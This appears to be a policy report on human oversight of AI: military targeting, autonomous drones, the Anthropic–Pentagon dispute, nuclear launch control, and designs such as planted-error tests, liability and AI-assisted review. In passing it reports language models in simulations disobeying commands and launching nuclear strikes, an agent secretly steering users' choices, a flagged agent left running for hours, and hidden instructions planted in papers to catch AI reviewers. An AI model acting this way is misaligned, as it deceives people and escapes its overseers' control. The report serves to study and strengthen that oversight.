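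According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. One said that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the reported error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people listed were not militants, and checking the target's sex would have caught hardly any of these mistakes.

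The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that attacking it was lawful. The officers' accounts are detailed and broadly consistent, but outsiders can't check them against the military's records. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected would help settle the dispute.

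If the report is accurate, a rule that a person must approve every target would not have helped much, because a person did approve them. Automation bias may have contributed, but the officers described a process that left no time to question the targets. Directive 3000.09 would also have barely applied to such a system, since it mostly regulates weapons, and here people chose to drop the bombs based on a list.

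### Drones without a link in Ukraine

Drones account for about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That figure includes drones that a person flies all the way to the target, so it does not measure autonomy.

There is good evidence that some drones can complete an attack after losing their link to the pilot. Usually, the pilot finds a target and locks the drone onto it, and software then steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. In a 2025 study for CSIS, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar estimated that this guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Even if the real gain is half as large, armies under fire would be reluctant to give it up.

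Drones that choose their own targets are harder to document. Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone could search for and select targets with AI. The agency had examined the drone's components, which included a small but powerful computer. But Ukraine is a party to the war, and a drone that can select targets may not do so on most flights. Neither army publishes figures on how often its drones attack targets that no person chose.

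Under the American directive, the first kind of drone is semi-autonomous as long as the pilot selected the target, and the second kind is autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating such definitions rather than replacing them. The distinction is worth keeping because a pilot who studies a vehicle for a minute before locking on may exercise more judgement than an analyst who approves a name in 20 seconds, even though the pilot loses contact before the strike. But an army could switch its drones from one kind to the other with a software update, and its opponent might never know.

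### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

A supplier can also try to impose a human-in-the-loop requirement through a contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense in July 2025. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and the negotiations failed.

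US policy permits autonomous weapons, so the department's wording, which covered any lawful use, would have allowed them. Anthropic's clause would have added a requirement that the directive doesn't contain.

On March 3 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This barred its products from defence contracts, including those of other companies that used Claude in their work for the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the department's fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. As evidence, the government said that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms.

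#### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached different results:

- On August 27 a federal court in California struck down the designation under a law about sabotage by an "adversary". It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains.
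- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that this law covers risks from "any person", so the government did not have to show hostile intent. It concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term had prompted the exclusion, and its public advocacy had not.

According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority thought the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model afterwards. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version after delivery. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under FASCSA too.

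On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Unless Anthropic wins, the department can keep excluding its products under the second law.

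#### Who should set the limit

The government has a serious argument. Voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, and officers need to know that their equipment will work. A soldier whose tool stopped working during an attack would have good reason to be angry, even if the supplier's motives were admirable. But Anthropic's refusal to sell its product for one purpose is different from switching it off during an operation. The department could also have bought from another supplier without barring its contractors from using Claude.

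Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons need human approval, but the dispute shows that a requirement is fragile when it rests on one supplier's contract. The June memorandum tells agencies to buy from several suppliers and to ensure that none of them can disable a system the military depends on. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. A supplier's refusal will then matter only if its competitors refuse too.

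Anthropic withstood the consequences of refusing, however. The company says that the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Adevărul. A large company with many civilian customers can evidently afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer, but a small drone maker that sells only to armed forces probably can't.

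### Nuclear launch

The strongest case for a lasting human-in-the-loop requirement is the decision to use nuclear weapons. On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control that decision. It was a political statement with no means of verification, and Biden left office two months later.

The US defence act for fiscal year 2025 similarly declares it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. It sets no penalty. The Senate committee's 2026 bill would go further and prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The bill does not ban AI from nuclear targeting, but Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed that ban separately.

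Human control is easier to maintain over nuclear weapons than over conventional targeting. An army may make thousands of targeting decisions a day, but a government hopes never to make a nuclear one, so human control requires very few people. A country whose submarines can survive a first strike also gains less from speed, because it can wait until it is certain of an attack and still retaliate. And a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and provoke retaliation.

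These differences change the incentives for restraint. A country with secure submarines gains little by automating its launch decisions, even if its rival has done so, because a second automatic system adds another way for a false alarm to start a war. It therefore has reason to keep human control even if it cannot inspect its rival's systems. This makes a requirement for human control over launch decisions much more stable than one for battlefield drones.

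The argument is weaker for a country that fears losing its leaders and weapons in a surprise attack. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if a strike killed its leadership. By most accounts, it still relied on a few officers in a bunker to order the launch. Even a government with that fear apparently wanted a person to make the final decision, though it let subordinates make it in place of its leaders.

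A human decision can also become a formality. A president might have ten minutes to respond to a warning, and AI may have selected and summarised everything on the screen. The US military's plan for connecting its forces, which includes nuclear command and communications, uses AI to interpret incoming data. Promising that a person will make the final decision does little to stop a false warning from misleading that person, and few people would have Stanislav Petrov's reasons to doubt it.

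Experiments give another reason for caution. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which five language models, playing national leaders, all tended to escalate conflicts. In a later study of 12 models, some disobeyed their supervisors' commands and launched nuclear strikes. These were games, and developers have since replaced the models, so the results are little evidence of how often a current system would do the same. But even a rare failure is enough to rule out handing over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because no government could test a system on real nuclear crises.

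### The UN talks

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. States have discussed them since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group scheduled its last two sessions under that mandate for March 2026 and August 31 to September 4, 2026, before a review conference that November.

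The group has worked on a text that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. It could recommend elements for a treaty but could not adopt one, so binding rules would require further negotiations. It works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for more talks, and Russia was one of the three states opposed. A year later the United States joined Russia in voting against a similar resolution.

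Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, where no single state has a veto. Governments did this to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. States that joined those treaties destroyed many weapons, and the bans made the rest harder to defend politically, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

The mine ban also shows what can happen when a rule binds only one side. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. They had obeyed it for years while an attack seemed unlikely. A ban on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would put these countries in the same position. Violations would also be harder to detect, because inspectors can find mines, but an army can hide a drone's autonomy in its software.

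## Designing requirements that are harder to evade

An inspector can test whether an insurer's reviewers are paying attention by putting a decision she knows to be wrong into their queue and seeing whether anyone catches it. It is harder to check whether a drone's software waits for human approval. Testing reviewers this way makes a requirement harder to evade. So does making errors more expensive for the firm, requiring public approval before a system goes into use, or applying the requirement to the firm's competitors too.

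A requirement can erode because reviewers stop reviewing, legislators repeal or narrow it, or business moves to firms and countries it does not cover. Most designs address only one of these problems, and some make another worse. For example, a rule that makes reviewers work harder also gives firms more reason to lobby against it.

### Recording a judgement first

Under a pre-commitment rule, the reviewer records her own decision before seeing the software's, so the software's answer can't anchor her. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that this leaves a record for auditors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests tracking how often such a record exists and how often the recorded decision differs from the software's. If a reviewer's first decision differs from the software's in 15 percent of cases but her final decision never does, she is deferring to the software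 every time they disagree, and an auditor can ask her why.

Requiring a reviewer to decide before she sees the AI's answer is expensive because she has to do the whole job herself, so the AI saves her little time. She can also evade the rule by typing the first answer that comes to mind. Buçinca and colleagues, whom Ghanem cites, found that making people decide first reduced their over-reliance on AI, but in the trial by Everett and colleagues the order made no significant difference to doctors' scores.

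A reviewer could also ask a second AI for the judgement she is supposed to make herself. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested for something similar in 2026, when it assigned some of its peer reviewers to a policy that banned AI, which they had all chosen or agreed to accept. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file that only an AI would normally read. It told the AI to include two phrases, picked at random from a list of 170,000, in its review.

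The test exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1 percent of all the conference's reviews, and a person checked each case. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers that the offenders had submitted. This is good evidence that a planted test can catch rule-breakers in practice and that an institution will impose a serious penalty. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that the method is easy to evade and may catch only careless offenders. It also doesn't measure the quality of a review. And an insurer that benefits from fast reviews has little reason to test its own staff this way, so a regulator would have to require it.

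### Minimum times and limits on cases

A minimum review time is simpler. For example, the software could keep the "approve" button locked for ten minutes. This would stop reviewers from signing denials in batches, but it would not make them read the file.

A limit on cases per reviewer works better against haste. If a reviewer may decide no more than 48 cases in an eight-hour day, she has ten minutes for each and gains nothing by finishing early. The limit is also a staffing requirement, because a firm that wants to make more decisions must hire more reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends related changes to the job, such as breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to output targets. It also recommends that no one who benefits from an approval should be the one to give it.

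These limits do nothing to prevent repeal or outside competition, and they increase the pressure for both because they require more staff. The hypothetical insurer would need about 93 reviewers to comply, whereas three would be enough to glance at every claim.

In some workplaces, no realistic number of people could review all of the AI's work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that the company's AI agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts (records of their activity) a week on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people review about 50. At ten minutes each, reviewing the flagged transcripts would take more than 400 full-time reviewers, and reviewing every transcript would take at least 200,000.

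A limit on cases therefore means choosing which decisions people should review. Ghanem would have a person approve actions that could do serious harm or cannot be undone. Machines could take reversible actions within limits set by a named person, and people would audit a sample afterwards. He predicts that when there are many decisions, carefully auditing a sample will catch more errors than having people approve every action.

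The insurer's figures suggest the opposite. If its AI makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong, reviewers who glance at every decision for 20 seconds need about 56 hours and catch three errors. In the same time they could review 333 decisions for ten minutes each, but that sample would contain only about three errors, and they would catch one. Sampling is still useful, because that one error may expose a fault that affects hundreds of other decisions. But it protects people only if somebody looks for the cause and corrects the other decisions. Ghanem presents his prediction as an untested hypothesis.

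### Practice without the machine

Some proposals would have reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, to slow deskilling. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares this to requiring pilots to fly regularly without the autopilot, and argues that institutions should have a duty to ensure it happens rather than rely on individuals' good intentions. Ghanem would also measure how many planted faults reviewers catch without help.

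If reviewers spent one day in ten on unaided work, the firm would lose part of that day's output, since people work more slowly without AI. That loss is probably small enough for the requirement to last in a profession that already requires regular training. But practice only preserves the ability to review and doesn't give reviewers more time, so a skilled doctor who has 1.2 seconds for each file will still miss nearly everything. The proposals also rely on argument rather than trials, so they don't show how much practice a reviewer needs, or whether people who can do a task well also notice when a machine does it badly.

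### Planting errors

Planting errors is the most direct way to test a reviewer. Suppose a regulator puts 200 in her queue and she catches 60. Her estimated catch rate is 60 divided by 200, or 30 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is:

`1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.064`

Her true catch rate for errors of this kind is therefore probably between 24 and 36 percent. A reviewer who glances at each file and catches 3 percent of errors would find about six of the 200 and hardly ever more than 15, so luck can't explain her finding 60. Unlike a count of overrides, this result doesn't depend on how often the machine errs.

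If a queue used to test a reviewer contains 200 known errors, it must also include correct decisions, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. A reviewer who rejects 40 of 200 correct decisions and only slightly more than 40 of the 200 errors can barely tell the two apart.

A regulator could measure a whole firm quickly but would need most of a year to measure one reviewer as precisely. If one case in 50 contains a planted error, a reviewer must see 10,000 cases to encounter 200 of them, which takes about 208 working days at 48 cases a day. The insurer's 93 reviewers would together see that many cases in just over two days. Somebody must also withdraw each planted decision before it takes effect.

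Regulators already require such tests in other fields, and Pistillo and colleagues give two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of airport staff, and clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results are known but undisclosed, or face sanctions. Both examples are good evidence that regulators can test people during real work. They are weaker evidence that such tests would work for people who review AI, because an AI's mistakes can be harder to define than a gun in a suitcase. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch in ordinary work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

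AI companies have not published a comparable test of their human reviewers. Apollo Research, which produced the report, has planted failures in records of agents' work to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. But Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its human review step, and OpenAI listed reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

Companies can also learn from real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that they record whether a person reviewed each piece of AI work, how much AI helped with the review, and when someone found each defect. A company that finds most defects after release would know that its reviewers are missing them. This method doesn't need artificial cases, but it can't count defects that nobody notices. Comparing defect rates across reviews may also mislead if managers send the riskiest work to their most careful reviewers.

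A firm that has to pass a test with planted errors can't rely on nominal review. It has to pay for real review, and the test doesn't make that cheaper.

### Liability for unverified output

Liability makes a review more valuable to a firm. Catalini and colleagues recommend liability because a firm that uses unverified AI keeps the gains while other people bear much of the risk.

The liability needed to make careful review worthwhile depends on how the law is written. In the original example, the AI errs in 1 percent of cases and each error does $1,000 of harm. An insurer that must pay for every error prefers a ten-minute review to a 20-second one only when an error costs it more than about $2,400, well above the harm it does.

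Suppose the law instead makes the insurer pay only for errors in decisions that nobody reviewed carefully. A ten-minute review then protects it from all liability, including liability for the errors its reviewers miss. Without the review, it would pay an average of 1 percent of the damages on each claim. The review costs $6.67, so it is worthwhile once damages exceed about $670 per error, which ordinary compensation of $1,000 would do.

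Many people who suffer an error never find out or never sue, so the damages in successful cases have to be larger:

| Share of errors for which the firm pays | Damages needed if it is liable for every error | Damages needed if careful review is a full defence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2,400 | $670 |
| 20% | $12,000 | $3,300 |
| 5% | $48,000 | $13,000 |

All these amounts rise tenfold if the AI errs in only 0.1 percent of cases, so liability high enough to secure careful review one year could be too low the next.

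If careful review is a full defence, customers harmed by errors that a careful reviewer misses receive nothing, and the insurer has a strong reason to exaggerate how careful its reviewers are. If courts accept a signature as proof of careful review, the law will encourage nominal review. How often reviewers catch planted errors would be better evidence, so this kind of liability works best together with such tests.

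Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how much someone should check an AI's drafts to minimise the total time lost, including the time other people lose to missed errors. Checking is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above:

`q† = κ / (c − R)`

Here `κ` is the average time to find an error that is present, `c` is the time lost if nobody finds it, and `R` is the time to repair it. If these are 5, 600 and 10 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85 percent.

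In this model, someone who checks optimally lets errors through at the threshold rate, however far the AI's error rate is above it. A better AI therefore makes the work faster but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until its error rate falls below the threshold. Higher liability does reduce them. If `c` doubles to 1,200 minutes, the threshold falls to about 0.42 percent, and half as many errors get through. The exact result depends on an assumption about how quickly people find errors, but it is a reason to raise liability even when the AI is improving.

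Liability can fail if reviewers trust the AI too much. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that had nine figures to check in each business brief. When the instructions understated the drafting AI's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs. It let none through when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment involved no people, so it is only weak evidence of how human reviewers would behave.

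#### Insurance

A company that can't afford to pay for a disaster has little financial reason to prevent one. Suppose a company worth $1 million runs a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of doing $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100 a year. If the law required it to insure the full amount, its annual premium would have to be at least $10,000. An insurer that offered a discount when reviewers catch a high share of errors would have its own reason to check the reviewers' work.

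Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell AI's work with a guarantee, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". Insuring the work this way could spread good practice faster than government inspection, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a client. But if every client pays the same premium, clients have less reason to review the work, since the insurer pays for the errors. Insurers may also struggle to price failures that have never happened or that would affect thousands of clients at once.

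Liability and insurance let the firm decide who reviews what, so they do more to ensure that mistakes are corrected than that people can refuse. They also do not protect a careful firm from foreign competitors that face neither. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether liability or insurance changes how carefully people review AI.

#### Taxes and subsidies

A government could instead tax automated output and use the money to subsidise human work. To increase review, it would have to refund the tax on claims that a person had reviewed carefully, because a tax on every AI decision would not by itself give the insurer a reason to have anyone look at the claim.

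When the AI errs in 1 percent of cases and the insurer bears the whole loss, the ten-minute review leaves the insurer about $3.75 a claim worse off than the 20-second one. A levy of slightly more than that, refundable after a careful review, would lead the insurer to choose the ten-minute review. This levy would be more than 37 times what the software costs. Once the AI errs in only 0.1 percent of cases, the levy would have to be about $6.20.

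A refund also gives insurers a reason to cheat. A 20-second review costs $0.22, so an insurer that passed it off as a careful one would keep more than $3.50 of the refund. The government would need to test the reviewers as well. It could also charge the levy on foreign AI services sold in the country, which would protect domestic firms at home but not abroad.

If the subsidy went to human work in general, it could preserve jobs even where review is pointless. Workers who received it would have a reason to defend the tax, though the government would come to depend on income from AI. There appears to be no evidence of how a levy like this works in practice, so these figures show only how large it might have to be.

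### Approval before a system goes into use

Green would move the main safeguard from the individual decision to the decision to adopt an algorithm at all. His proposal, which he calls institutional oversight, has two stages:

1. The government agency writes a justification for using the algorithm. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is untrustworthy or doesn't suit the decision, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it must show evidence that this works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
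2. The agency publishes the justification, and it may not use the algorithm until the public has had the chance to review it and has approved it through a democratic process.

Under such a requirement, Australia's welfare agency would have had to justify its Robodebt scheme before sending any demands. It would have had to explain why dividing someone's annual income by 26 was a fair way to establish what they earned each fortnight. It could have tested the method on people whose payslips it already had, and the test would have exposed the errors. Publishing the justification would also have made it harder to leave out the legal advice that the method needed a change in the law.

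Of the designs discussed here, this one is the best at preventing errors that recur across many decisions. It also stops an agency from using a reviewer as an excuse for a bad system, because the agency would need evidence that the reviewer catches the system's mistakes. Competition is a minor problem, since most public agencies have no rivals.

The proposal has weaknesses. It covers only government, so it would not have applied to Cigna. The agency that gathers the evidence has an interest in the result. Officials and citizens may approve a long technical report without reading it, so oversight would still be nominal, only at a higher level. An approval can also go out of date when the agency updates the software or gives its reviewers more cases, though a legislature could make approvals expire unless the agency repeats its tests.

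Such procedures can also be hard to defend politically. When Colorado rewrote its AI law, it dropped the annual impact assessments but kept a right to human review. Legislators may find such a right easier to defend because voters can imagine using it, while few would read an impact assessment.

Green has strong evidence that human oversight often fails, but that evidence does not show that public approval would work better. Researchers could test this by comparing agencies that must win public approval with similar agencies that do not have to.

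### Shared rules and inspection

A rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of skipping review. A government can extend its rule to foreign firms that sell in its market, as the EU does with its AI Act. This protects firms at home that keep human review, but they can still lose business elsewhere unless other countries adopt the same rule.

A shared rule protects careful firms only if inspectors can catch those that cheat. Suppose the countries agree that reviewers must catch at least 20 percent of planted errors, and that inspectors will plant 200 in each test. A firm whose reviewers catch 30 percent on average would fail by bad luck about once in a thousand tests, while a firm whose reviewers catch 3 percent would almost certainly fail every time.

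The penalty then has to exceed what the firm saves. Once the insurer's AI errs in only 0.1 percent of cases, hurried reviews save the insurer about $6.2 million a year on a million claims. A penalty slightly above that amount would be enough if inspectors tested every firm each year, but it would have to exceed $62 million if they tested one firm in ten. Inspectors would have to plant the errors themselves and without warning, since a firm that knew the date could give its reviewers more time that week. Governments would find these inspections much easier to accept than inspections under an arms agreement, because an insurer's queue contains private information but no military secrets.

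Voluntary disclosure by AI companies falls far short of such a system. Pistillo and colleagues point out that each company chooses what to publish and how to measure it. In November 2026, the research organisation METR published the most extensive independent assessment so far, which examined Anthropic. But the public version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check of how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped midway through the project.

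Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body to set a common standard. Companies would report how many planted flaws get past both their monitors and their reviewers, which decisions they reserve for people, and how often those people reject flawed proposals planted for them. They would also report how long people take to deal with a problem. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the agent for another 2.5 hours.

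Response times could get much worse in a crisis. A team that reviews 50 transcripts a week would need almost two years to work through 5,000 flags. It could probably speed up in an emergency, but nobody knows by how much.

A common standard would make it easier to compare companies and would help legislators notice when human review is failing. It would not bind companies in countries that reject it. Because the proposal concentrates on disclosure, it also would not by itself force a company to hire more reviewers, and governments would need separate powers to do that.

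### AI that helps people check AI

Designs that demand more careful review raise the firm's costs, but AI that helps reviewers could lower them. If a program found the relevant pages of each file, the insurer's reviewers might do the same work in two minutes instead of ten. Each review would then cost $1.33 and, at the original error rate, save $3.00, so the insurer would choose to review files even if no law required it. That would reduce both the pressure for repeal and the advantage of competitors that skip review.

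Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93, so using several checkers is much better than relying on one. However, the experiment didn't count false alarms, which a person would have to sort through. The seven errors that every system missed were places where he had removed information from a paper. A reviewer who checks only the passages the AI flags would probably miss them too.

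Shared blind spots can make checks look better than they are. Ghanem proposes comparing how often a checker misses independently planted errors with how often it misses the first AI's real errors. Suppose it misses 20 percent of the planted errors but 60 percent of the real ones. If the first AI errs in 1 percent of cases, a firm that looked only at the planted errors would expect 0.2 percent of its decisions to be wrong after the check, when in fact 0.6 percent would be.

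Using models from different developers can reduce this problem, but Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. A firm should therefore repeat the comparison whenever it changes either model.

People can also limit the damage from errors the AI misses by checking some of the cases it doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments under SNAP, the main US food aid programme. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target for payment errors by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 did so by adding ordinary review of other cases. When the AI flagged all the errors it could detect, 21 reached the target with flagged cases alone and 27 with both kinds of review. Ordinary review made the results depend less on how many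 errors the AI flagged. The simulation relies on assumptions about how well the AI and the reviewers perform, so real agencies might do worse.

A person who relies on AI to check AI may see only a summary of what the AI did. Pistillo and colleagues describe how, at Anthropic, AI filters and summarises what the monitors flag before people choose about 50 transcripts a week to read. Those people can't see what the filter removed. The report also cites a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. Some might have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many the agent persuaded. Reviewers could protect themselves by reading some original records chosen at random, including ones that no monitor flagged.

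A little evidence from real use is available on what people add to automated checks. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) follows a working system of AI agents that had 22 incidents. People who looked at the system's output as users noticed about 70 percent of the incidents, while automated tests caught almost none of the failures that produced plausible output. The developers then built a program that checks daily for known failure patterns. It caught none of the four incidents they had held back to test it, so they rely on it to catch repeated failures and on people to notice new ones. Four incidents in one system are too few to be conclusive. The people who noticed the failures were also using the finished output, so their success supports letting users report errors more than it supports requiring a signature on every decision.
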